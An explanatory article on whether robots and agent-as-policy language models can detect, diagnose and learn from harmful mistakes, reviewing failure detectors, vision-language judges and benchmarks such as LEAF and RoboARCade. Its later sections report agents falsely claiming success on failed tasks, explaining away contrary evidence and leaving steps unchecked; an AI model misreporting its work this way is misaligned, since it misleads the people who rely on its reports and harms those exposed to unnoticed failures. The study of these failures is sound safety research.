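# Can robots learn from harmful mistakes and avoid repeating them in new situations?

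## What it takes to learn from a harmful mistake

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless car. It moves heavy, hot or fast things around people and animals, so its mistakes can injure them. Engineers test these machines before release, but they can't test them in every kitchen and street, so some mistakes will only come to light in use. Preventing similar accidents then depends on whether the agent, or the company behind it, can learn from the first one and change the agent's behaviour, including in places that look nothing like the original scene.

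Suppose a household robot is cooking dinner. It moves a frying pan from the hob to a spot near the edge of the counter, then turns away to lay the table. A cat smells fish and jumps up, the pan tips, and hot oil burns the cat's leg. Will the robot make the same mistake again?

### The hopeful argument

The hopeful view is that a robot will rarely, if ever, repeat a harmful mistake. A robot that can cook in a kitchen it has never seen must already be good at learning, since no programmer could have written down where everything would be. An injury is also unusually strong evidence. A robot can learn much more from burning a cat than from most of what it sees in a day, because pans usually stay where it puts them.

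A small calculation shows how much a robot can learn from one injury. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Suppose the robot's prior gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that a pan near the edge is dangerous in a home with a cat. Suppose also that one such pan in 20 causes an injury if the hypothesis is true, and one in 10,000 does if it is false. A single burned cat is then 500 times likelier if the hypothesis is true, and Bayes' rule raises its probability from 5% to about 96%. These figures are invented, but any figures that make injuries very rare when the practice is safe will give a similar jump. Robots also have an advantage over people, because a company can copy what one machine has learned into thousands of others. One cat's injury might therefore protect cats in other homes.

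This is a good argument, and its premises are often true, but "learns well" covers four separate tasks. The robot has to notice the harm, which happened behind its back. It has to identify the cause as the pan's place on the counter, even though the fish, the cat and the robot's turning away were also present. It has to change its behaviour, because a correct diagnosis prevents harm only if it affects what the robot does. And it has to apply the change in different situations, such as another house with a kettle on a low table and a toddler instead of a cat. The calculation above left out the hardest parts by starting with a robot that already knew about the injury and had the right hypothesis to test.

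Suppose the robot manages each of the four steps 90% of the time, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The chance that it gets through all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

So a robot that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the four steps still fails to learn the lesson about one time in three. To succeed 90% of the time overall, it would need to succeed about 97.4% of the time at each step. These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent, which is a simplification. With 90% success at each step, the overall rate could be as high as 90% if the robot fails on the same accidents at every step, or as low as 60% if its failures never overlap.

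A robot that fails to learn from one accident may learn from the next if the failure was due to chance. If each accident gave it an independent 66% chance of learning, a robot would need about one and a half accidents on average to learn the lesson, and only about 12% of robots would still not have learned it after two. Another accident doesn't help if the failure is systematic. For example, a robot with no camera facing the counter misses the second burned cat for the same reason it missed the first.

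### Mistakes of competence and harms the objective ignores

All this assumes that a burned cat counts as a bad result for the robot, and it may not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents with AI systems by where in the design things went wrong. Sometimes the designers specify the right objective, but the system chooses badly because it has poor data or too weak a model. Sometimes the objective itself is wrong, and then harm follows even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The paper's example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, and its reward will not fall. The designers can add a penalty for breaking that vase, but nobody can list everything a robot could break in a home.

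One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the robot would have done if it had known exactly where the cat was and what the pan would do. If it would have put the pan somewhere else, the accident was a mistake of competence, and learning can help. If it would have put the pan in the same spot because its objective was only to serve dinner on time, more knowledge wouldn't change its behavior. The burn is a harm in either case, but it is an error from the robot's side only if it is bad by the robot's own objective or feedback.

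The hopeful argument is therefore about errors. Its defenders might answer that many robots now run on models trained on a vast amount of human writing, and that nobody needs to explain to such a model that burning a cat is bad. That probably narrows the gap, but a model that can state that people care about cats may still not give the cat weight when told only to make dinner. In an intermediate case, the objective is right but impractical to check often. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but cannot ask the owner about every object. Similarly, an owner who finds the burn that evening and tells the robot gives feedback that is accurate but rare and late.

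### How a robot decides what to do

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does. In modern robots, the policy is usually a neural network, and two designs currently matter most.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a large multimodal language model that Google trained to produce robot actions directly and announced in July 2023. A VLA learns most of its physical skill from large collections of robot data.

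In an agent-as-policy robot, a general multimodal model, of the kind that also writes software and answers questions, controls the robot directly by reasoning in text and issuing commands through tools. This approach is very new. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues, describes language models taking on lower levels of robot control over several years, first choosing among ready-made skills, then writing programs that computed the motion. In 2026, evaluations showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 issuing low-level commands themselves, without any changes to their networks for this purpose. The survey adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether those models' training already included robot data.

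This difference matters in the cat example. A model that reasons in text can, at least in principle, write down that the pan was too near the edge, while a VLA on its own has no obvious place to record this. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, goes further and argues that VLAs by themselves cannot diagnose errors during a task. That may be a little strong, since a VLA keeps receiving new camera images and can try again to grasp something it has dropped, but it can do so without working out why the first attempt failed.

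### Three time scales of learning

"The robot learned from its mistake" can describe three quite different events, which happen at different speeds and change different parts of the system.

The fastest is correction within an episode, meaning a single run at a task. Dong and colleagues describe software around the model that keeps a short-term memory of the goal, the observations so far and the model's earlier outputs. After each action, the software checks the result against the current subgoal and calls the model again, which may continue, retry, make a new plan, ask for help or stop. The effect of removing part of this memory was tested on RoboColiseum, a simulated arena for robot control. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts with the full system, but in only two when the testers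 removed the record of its earlier steps. In the other two, it picked up the block and then tried the same failed placement over and over. Four layouts are very few, but the repeated attempts suggest that the model kept choosing the same placement because it had no record of having just tried it.

Correcting the mistake within the episode is too late to prevent the burn to the cat's leg, though the robot can still move the pan and alert the owner.

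Memory across attempts is slower and carries something from one episode into later ones while the agent's network stays the same. A lesson memory consists of written notes or rules from past episodes that the agent reads before it acts. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes this kind of memory in its procedure. Each model controls a simulated humanoid through five practice episodes of a task and keeps only the files it wrote, which may hold notes, code or skills. It then faces ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, and starts each from a fresh copy of those files.

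Retraining is the slowest method. Engineers gather records from many robots, adjust the network's parameters and send the new version to the whole fleet. Much of this learning takes place in the company rather than in any robot, with people deciding which failures to study. AI is starting to do some of this work. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model analyses failed tasks and turns real scenes into simulated training data.

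Success at one of these scales is weak evidence of success at the others. A robot may recover from dropping a spoon today and drop it the same way tomorrow because it stored nothing from the episode. A household robot may keep a note about the cat in its home, while another robot running the same model next door has no record of that cat.

### What robots can do in late 2026

The hopeful argument depends on robots being "capable", and they have become much more capable within a few months. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). Gasgoo reports tests on more than 200 tasks, and a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany in which humanoid robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers with 96% success. The trial was a proof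 of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the line. Results on chores are more mixed. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closes the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time and sweeps rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. Its predecessor never managed either task.

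General models are just as uneven. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. In every navigation episode, every model walked the humanoid to its goal without disturbing a package, and Astra was perfect at the toy piano and the abacus. But 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

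Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to late November. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits somewhat from excitement about robots, but its figures also show that more than half of the tasks remain below that mark. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* found no evidence in the research it covers of sustained, unattended operation across a broad domain.

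These numbers measure whether a robot completes a task, and are much weaker evidence of whether it learns from failing one. Even the 61 out of 100, which came after practice, combines what the model could already do with what it learned from practice.

### Where the argument may break down

Learning is harder for a robot in a home because it meets situations unlike those it learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot that meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. They worry less about the poor performance than about the confidence that can accompany it, because a robot that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one has no reason to slow down or ask.

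An agent needs to explore to find out what it does not know. Exploring means taking an action to learn its effects, rather than because it currently looks best. A mistake that would only lose a few points in a video game can kill a cat in a kitchen. For this reason, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) presents safe exploration as a research problem, using the example of a robot that must experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper notes that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger, and suggests that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to avoid the danger.

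Three problems are more fundamental than a lack of skill. Some harms cannot be undone, so learning from them afterwards does not help whoever was hurt. An agent may also keep repeating a harmful habit because it looks best, and never try the action that would reveal the mistake. Finally, an agent may receive the evidence and still not change its beliefs if its prior rules out the true explanation or makes another fit equally well.

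## Noticing that harm has been done

A household robot has four main ways to find out that it has hurt someone. Sensors in its joints and grippers measure force and contact. Cameras show what is in view. A failure detector, a program that monitors the robot's behaviour or its neural network for signs of trouble, can raise an alarm. People can also tell the robot. Each of these misses some harms, and the robot can't learn from a harm that all of them miss.

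A dropped cup is easy to notice, since the load on the gripper vanishes and the camera shows pieces on the floor. A light knock against a door frame may show up only as a force. The robot's cameras and grippers could not detect the burned cat behind it, although a microphone might have picked up the yowl. Other harms become apparent only after the task is over. If the robot undercooks a chicken, the family falls ill the next day, when the software has already recorded the meal as a success. A fast-moving arm may also frighten a visitor who says nothing and goes home early. The robot would learn of either harm only if someone told it, and people don't report everything. Outside the home, other people's cameras can help. Cameras on school buses, for example, have recorded violations by driverless cars.

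Force sensors can also register the harmless contact a robot makes all day, and a handshake and a shove may give similar readings. A failure detector is meant to assess how the whole run is going.

### How a failure detector works

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for VLAs. At every time step, the detector copies the numbers, called features, in the last layer of the robot's network, just before the network turns them into movements. When the researchers plotted these features, those from failing runs landed in the same region even when the tasks were different. In one run, the features moved into that region as the robot dropped a pot. The shared region suggested that one detector could work for many tasks.

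A second, much smaller network turns the features into a score. In one version, each time step adds a number between 0 and 1, so the score climbs quickly when a run is going badly. The researchers train this network on past runs labeled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. Scoring takes less than a thousandth of a second per step.

The score then needs a threshold. SAFE borrows its method from FAIL-Detect, a detector that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* The method is a form of conformal calibration, which uses scores from past runs to set a limit with a known error rate. Engineers collect successful runs that the detector did not train on and divide them into two groups. From the first group they compute the average score μ(t) at each time t, and a scale σ(t) for how much scores vary.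 For each run j in the second group, they then find how far its score s rose above the average at its worst moment:

D_j = max over t of [s_j(t) − μ(t)] / σ(t).

(The paper's appendix prints the subtraction the other way round. This looks like a slip, because an upper limit has to measure how far scores rise.) Suppose the second group has N runs and the engineers will accept a false-alarm rate of α. They sort the N values of D from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this value is h, the alarm sounds whenever

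s(t) > μ(t) + h × σ(t).

In a new successful run, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is guaranteed to be at most α. For example, with 19 calibration runs in the second group and α at 5%, h is the largest of the 19 values. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the new one exceeds h at most one time in 20. The guarantee requires only exchangeability, so it holds however good or bad the score is.

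The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it. It also applies to each run separately, so a robot that does 40 chores a day could average two false alarms a day at α = 5%.

A more basic limitation is that "successful" here means the robot completed its task. The robot that put the pan near the edge of the counter did complete its task of moving the pan off the hob. Unless someone relabels that run, engineers may use it as an example of success, and the detector will learn not to flag similar runs.

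### Detectors in unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift violates exchangeability. In a new kitchen, different light, objects and robot movements change the features, so the score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to failure. A threshold set in the old kitchens then has no guaranteed error rate.

Xu and colleagues tested failure detectors on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The detectors learn only from successful runs, and many score how unusual the robot's observations look. The best detector in each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers then crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white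 and grey ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successes. The researchers note that these successes were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but a robot that has just arrived in a kitchen has no such runs.

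SAFE's results look better. In simulation, its simpler version gave a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one about 81% of the time on tasks from its training set and 78% on tasks it had not seen. But this measure doesn't use a threshold, so it can be high even when the threshold for flagging failures works badly. It also counts scores from the whole run, including after the robot has failed, so the peak may come too late to prevent the failure, though still soon enough for the robot to learn from it.

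In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by counting only alarms that came no later than the failure. They trained their detector on the moments leading up to failures. Its score was the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at best. On a real robot, the detector scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on an unfamiliar one, while a version of SAFE scored 45% and 25%, so neither gave much early warning on the unfamiliar task.

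Their calibration is a clearer improvement. It limits false alarms and missed failures together, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions of the experiment, depending on the limits. In the remaining repetitions, the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks 40% to 86% of the time, compared with at most 21% for two older methods. Fourteen repetitions is a small sample, but getting no threshold is useful in itself, because engineers learn before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

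Another remedy is to make the calibration runs more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. It measured the result with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. With one VLA on a real robot, F1 improved from 0.41 for SAFE to 0.54, averaged over nine alarm settings. However, calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

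Other recent detectors add information about timing. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold like SAFE's to estimate when a failure began, which could help narrow down the action responsible. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the scene will look after a proposed action and scores that prediction before the robot moves. In simulation, it beat the strongest earlier detector by up to 12.7% on a measure that rewards both accuracy and early warning.

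### Vision-language models as judges

Engineers can also show a recording to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and ask whether the robot succeeded. Duan and colleagues presented an early model built for this, AHA, at the ICLR conference in 2025. It gives a verdict and a short explanation. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AHA was trained on data from simulated robots whose movements researchers had deliberately spoiled, for example by leaving the gripper open. Qi and colleagues found that AHA did not generalise to kinds of failure that were not in its training data.

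The ARMOR model produces a verdict and an explanation separately, then takes both as input and revises them over several rounds. It does this several times in parallel and keeps the most confident answer. It can also learn from large numbers of runs labeled only as success or failure, and warehouse systems log these labels automatically. On two simulated datasets from the AHA work, ARMOR's verdicts were right 92% and 99% of the time, compared with 64% and 79% for a model trained in AHA's style. On two datasets from real warehouses, ARMOR still did better than the AHA-style model but was right only about 73% of the time.

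A broader test gave a similar figure for other models. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, most of them with real robots. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77% balanced accuracy. All five models that other researchers had built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The test did not include AHA or ARMOR, and the strongest general models of late 2026 are newer than those it covered, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

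Later models may score higher but still make the same kinds of errors. The models tested did well when they could judge success from which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on whether two things were touching. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, none scored above 60%. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". More reasoning did not fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the important region raised the best model's score by about two percentage points. If a model with this bias towards success chooses the training data, it will leave in failed attempts as examples to imitate.

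Contact matters even more when the question is whether the robot has hit something. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, showed three models short clips of a simulated robot sharing a home with a person. The models had to say whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. When it was touching a wall or furniture, they were right only 21.5% of the time on average, although random guessing would give 33%. They often described the scene correctly. In one clip, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's arm, and the model mentioned the wall but decided that there was no collision because the robot's body was behind the camera. The model had the visual evidence but did not connect it to the position of the robot's body. (An agent may also notice that something is wrong and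 explain it away, which is a failure of diagnosis.)

The best F1, averaged over the three answers, was 56%, compared with 74% for a human expert on clips from the same camera views. With only the robot's arm camera and a view from the person's head, the expert was also poor at spotting contact with the surroundings, because a light touch may leave no visible trace. A force sensor might detect such contact immediately, but the models received no readings from the robot's body. A smaller test on real recordings suggests that the simulation did not cause the low scores. GPT-5.5 had to tell safe moments from near-collisions and was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Its answers agreed with its own estimates of distance and movement in 49 of 50 clips, so the main problem was its poor estimates.

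### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that engineers build a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and sounds a false alarm on only 5% of harmless ones. This is much better than these systems usually manage on real robots. Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate how often an alarm is right, and the same formula applies here:

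P(harm | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019.

Of 100,000 actions, 100 would be harmful, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many failures. In FailBench, 54% of attempts fail, and the SAFE researchers collected equal numbers of failures and successes on their real robot. If half of all actions were harmful, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

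A robot that treated every alarm as a mistake would therefore draw 98 of every 100 lessons from actions that did no harm. The towel experiments suggest that these false alarms can cluster in unfamiliar situations, in which case the robot would learn to avoid whatever is new. Random false alarms might do little more than make it hesitant. If the software counts every run without an alarm as a success, retraining on those runs will reinforce any harmful behaviour that the detector missed.

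Alarms are still useful for deciding what to check. A reviewer who checked only the flagged actions would examine 5,090 instead of 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 harms. A second detector could also help. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 27% of the actions both flagged would be harmful, though both would flag only 90% of the harms. Independent errors are hard to get from models that use the same video. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone. A force sensor or a person's report is more likely than another video model to catch what a camera misses.

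The cat example shows that an alarm is much weaker evidence than a confirmed injury. With the figures used earlier, one burned cat raised the robot's probability that pans near the edge are dangerous from 5% to about 96%. An unchecked alarm from this detector would raise it only to about 9%. The robot could instead compare how often the alarm sounds for pans near the edge and for pans further back. If one in 20 pans near the edge burns a cat and pans further back never do, the alarm rates would be 9.5% and 5%. The robot would need about 500 placements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then it would have caused about 25 burns, although a report from the owner after the first burn would have given it stronger evidence.

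## Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose that evening the owner tells the robot that hot oil from the pan burned the cat. The robot now knows about the harm but still has to work out why it happened. The pan's position, the fish, the cat and the robot's turning away could each have contributed, and a single accident gives little information about which did.

Bayes' rule shows why. For two explanations A and B,

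P(A | burn) / P(B | burn) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(burn | A) / P(burn | B)].

The burn changes the relative probabilities of A and B only if it was more likely under one than under the other. In the earlier calculation, the right hypothesis started at 5% and the only alternative was bad luck. Suppose the robot also gives 5% to the hypothesis that frying fish endangers cats wherever the pan stands, and that this danger would also cause an injury one time in 20. After the burn, each of the two explanations has a probability of about 49%. The robot has learned that something about that dinner was dangerous, but it can't tell which explanation is right.

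More burns under the same conditions wouldn't show whether the fish or the pan's position was the cause. The robot would have to fry fish with the pan further back, or fry something else near the edge. Both factors may also have contributed. If the cat jumped because of the fish and the pan tipped because it was near the edge, changing either the food or the pan's position would have prevented the burn. But a robot that learned only to avoid fish would still leave a pan of chicken near the edge.

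### Why the robot can't just run the scene again

The cause of a robot's failure is hard to isolate because a physical scene never returns to exactly the same state, whereas a programmer looking for the cause of a crash can change one line of code and run the program again. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, notes that small differences in lighting, object placement and hardware wear can change how hard a task is. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that the measured success rate of the same model on the same task, with the same props, can range from 0% to 100%, partly because different testers set out the objects differently.

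Accidents in the kitchen are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose the robot starts putting the pan further back and the cat isn't burned for two weeks. If moving the pan made no difference and the cat is still burned at one such dinner in 20, the chance of 14 dinners without a burn is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%.

Simulators allow exact reruns, so researchers can measure how much reruns help. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives results from Embodied First Exam, a benchmark of simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the benchmark's 391 core tasks using only the robot's sensors. It solved 53% when it could also return to saved states any number of times, and 68% when it could look up the exact state of every object as well, neither of which a robot in a home can do.

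Exact reruns also show that some failures have two causes. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand while pushing a door with the other. The door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned, and the robot can't see how hard it must push. In 119 attempts, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak. When the researchers replayed these attempts, correcting only the timing opened the door in three, only pushing harder opened it in none, and doing both opened it in 81. When the hand with the key was late, the robot's sensors couldn't reveal whether the push had also been too weak.

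A robot can sometimes correct a failure without knowing its cause. A repair method that always assumed a single cause fixed 211 of 386 blocked attempts to open a door within two tries. A method that made the likeliest correction first, then both corrections if the door stayed shut, fixed 297, as many as a method that knew the true causes. In the cat's kitchen, the robot could likewise both put the pan further back and keep the cat out while frying. This works when the precautions take little time or effort and the robot's list includes the right one.

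### Slips and hidden-cause failures

Some failures need almost no diagnosis. A slip, such as a missed grasp, is a failure of execution that a robot can fix by repeating the same plan. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) uses the word similarly, for a robot that reaches for the right bottle but fails to open its gripper and pushes the bottle instead.

A hidden-cause failure recurs until the agent changes its plan, because the plan rests on a false assumption. If a lock opens only anticlockwise, a robot that keeps turning the key clockwise will fail however carefully it turns. Burning the cat was probably a hidden-cause failure too. The robot put the pan where it meant to but wrongly assumed that the pan would stay there.

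*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around failures of this kind, called "traps". It has 40 simulated tabletop tasks with three instances each. Each task uses an agent-as-policy robot with one arm, and the model receives two camera images and a reading of the arm's position after each command. The instructions omit the hidden cause, which might be a transparent obstacle, an off-centre weight or a key that turns only one way. Six of the tasks chain several causes together. To check that every instance was fair, the researchers confirmed that a scripted policy succeeded when given the cause and that another failed without it.

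The agent gets up to three attempts and learns after each only whether it succeeded. In 34 of the tasks, the scene then resets with the same layout and the same hidden cause, so a retry tests whether the agent can solve the problem it just failed, not whether it would recognise a similar problem elsewhere.

GPT-6 Astra solved 50.0% of the instances on its first attempt and 86.7% within three. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.5% and 82.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 87% of its first-attempt successes, Astra made an error and corrected it along the way. Both models usually succeeded on the first attempt when the arm was slightly misaligned or an obvious grasp was blocked, but they solved only 20% of instances with misleading shapes or transparent parts and 33% of those with hidden weights or friction. Weaker models did far worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, solved 7.5%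 on the first attempt and 24.2% within three.

Luck alone could produce the rise from 50.0% to 86.7%. An agent that remembered nothing and had an even chance on every try would solve 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of instances within three attempts. To check whether the agents were learning, the researchers also gave the retries on tasks that reset to fresh agents with no record of earlier attempts. Astra's success rate on these tasks was 45% on the first attempt, 62% after two memory-free retries and 86% when it kept its history. Opus 5.5 went from 44% to 58% without memory and 79% with it. Keeping the history therefore added 24.5 percentage points for Astra and 21.6 for Opus 5.5.

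Failures with hidden causes also tended to persist in the control. Retrying without memory brought Astra's success rate to only 62%, when it would have reached about 83% if each attempt had an independent 45% chance of success. This is probably because an agent with no memory of earlier attempts tends to start from the same false assumption.

The type of record also matters. Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt on 57 of the instances that reset, then solved 36 of them with its full history. Fresh agents solved 29 with the images and the robot's readings, 22 with only the images, and 14 with no record. The readings show details that are easy to miss in a picture, such as the arm stopping two centimetres early.

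Xie and colleagues also trained four specialised robot policies, two of them VLAs, on successful runs from the benchmark. On 31 instances held back from training, the best policy solved 16% on the first attempt, and none solved more than 23% within three attempts. Training on successful runs evidently gave the policies little ability to recover from failure.

### What changes when the agent knows the cause

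An agent may fail a retry because it doesn't know what went wrong or because it can't carry out the correction. To distinguish these causes, Xie and colleagues took eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties and collected each model's failed first attempts. They then gave fresh agents the record of a failed attempt and one of four levels of information, each adding to the one before, and allowed them one retry.

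| Model | Only that it failed | Plus the measured error | Plus the hidden cause | Plus a tested repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 53% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% | 25% | 61% | 58% |

These percentages come from 28 to 36 retries each, so small differences mean little, but knowing the cause clearly helped Opus 5.5. It recovered in 13 of 30 retries when it knew only that it had failed, and in 28 of 30 when it knew the cause. It could already carry out nearly every repair but lacked the right explanation. Knowing the cause helped Sonnet 5.5 less because it also had trouble grasping. It kept hold of the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus.

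Opus did slightly worse with a tested repair than with the cause alone. The researchers think agents followed the repair too rigidly when the scene differed a little from what they expected. That is plausible, but the difference is only three retries.

Agents that didn't know the cause of a failure often repeated the choice that led to it. In one task, a thin card lies on a shelf with a hidden weight at one end, and it tips off if the robot slides that end out first. After this happened, Astra and Opus slid out the weighted end again in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, one of four identical-looking boxes is an empty carton that collapses under load. After a collapse, the next attempt failed the same way in 15 of 17 cases across four models. These failures were easy to see, so the agents had noticed them but drawn the wrong lesson.

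When GPT and Opus models missed the cause of a failure, their reasoning logs show that they blamed a slip in 51% of attempts and adjusted speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the strange observation as a normal part of the scene. Retrying more carefully is sensible after a slip, but it doesn't address a hidden cause.

### The transparent lid

In one task, the robot must put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box. A nearly invisible lid covers the blue box. Four models made 36 attempts in total and never removed the lid.

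Xie and colleagues follow Opus 5.5 through three runs of one instance. In the first, it wrote a short program to find red and blue pixels in the camera image. The program located the cubes well but couldn't detect a clear lid. The robot released all four cubes over the right boxes, and Opus reported success even though both blue cubes were resting on the lid.

In the second run, a fresh agent had the record of that attempt and knew it had failed. It told the arm to lower a blue cube to a height of 4.5 cm, but the arm stopped at 6.14 cm. The agent decided the cube had caught on the front wall of the box. It lifted the cube, moved it further inwards and tried again, but the arm stopped at the same height.

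That second stop was good evidence against the agent's explanation. A cube caught on a wall should come free when it moves away from the wall, whereas a flat lid would stop it at the same height in both places. But the agent opened the gripper, looked from above and concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box. It used its remaining commands for small sideways adjustments.

In the third run, the researchers told another fresh agent that a lid was stopping the cubes. The agent closed its empty gripper and lowered it slowly over the box until it stopped at 6.14 cm, about two centimetres above its target. This confirmed that the lid was there and showed how high it was. The agent then set the gripper just below the lid's edge, pushed the lid off sideways and placed all the cubes correctly.

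The probe took one command and risked nothing. Any of the earlier agents could have run it, but this agent already knew what to look for. So the episode is better evidence that a probe can test an explanation than that agents will think of the right one themselves.

On this task and one with a deceptively long phone, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Only 14% of the false claims came after the agent had looked at the scene following the final release. (Opus 5.5 helped label these claims, and people reviewed all the labels.) Telling Opus to verify every goal raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while it succeeded 88% of the time when it knew the cause. A camera check doesn't help much if a cube on a box's clear lid looks like it is inside the box.

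Agents also undid their own work, for instance by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. On 13 tasks that record such steps, this happened in 36% of Opus's attempts and about half of Astra's. Depending on the model, agents repaired all of the damage in only 10% to 32% of those attempts. They tended to mark a step as done and not check it again. A robot could leave a pan on the counter and forget about it in the same way.

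### Repeated failures in other tests

LEAF deliberately uses tasks where the obvious plan fails, so its figures show how agents handle hidden causes, not how often they encounter them. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 22 simulated tasks, most of which were not designed this way. Misunderstanding the scene caused failure in only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. More often, subtasks failed because agents chose a poor way to handle an object or carried out a good one imprecisely.

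After trying a wrong approach, GPT-5.6 Sol still repeated it on 76% of retries and recovered only 2% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 26% of the time with the same controls. Here too, agents often falsely claimed success, with rates ranging from 24% of attempted subtasks for Astra to 39% for Claude Opus 5.

An agent can repeatedly describe its failure correctly without managing to correct it. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a virtual 3D world where they moved a character with navigation tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to speak to a woman across a table on a raised platform. It dropped off the platform, climbed back and planned to approach "more carefully". It changed the distance and its route, but dropped off again. Seventeen rounds after that first plan, it wrote "I keep dropping off the platform" and proposed a more direct approach. It was still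 trying when it reached the limit of 100 rounds. The falls only delayed it, but a heavy robot might have injured someone the first time it fell.

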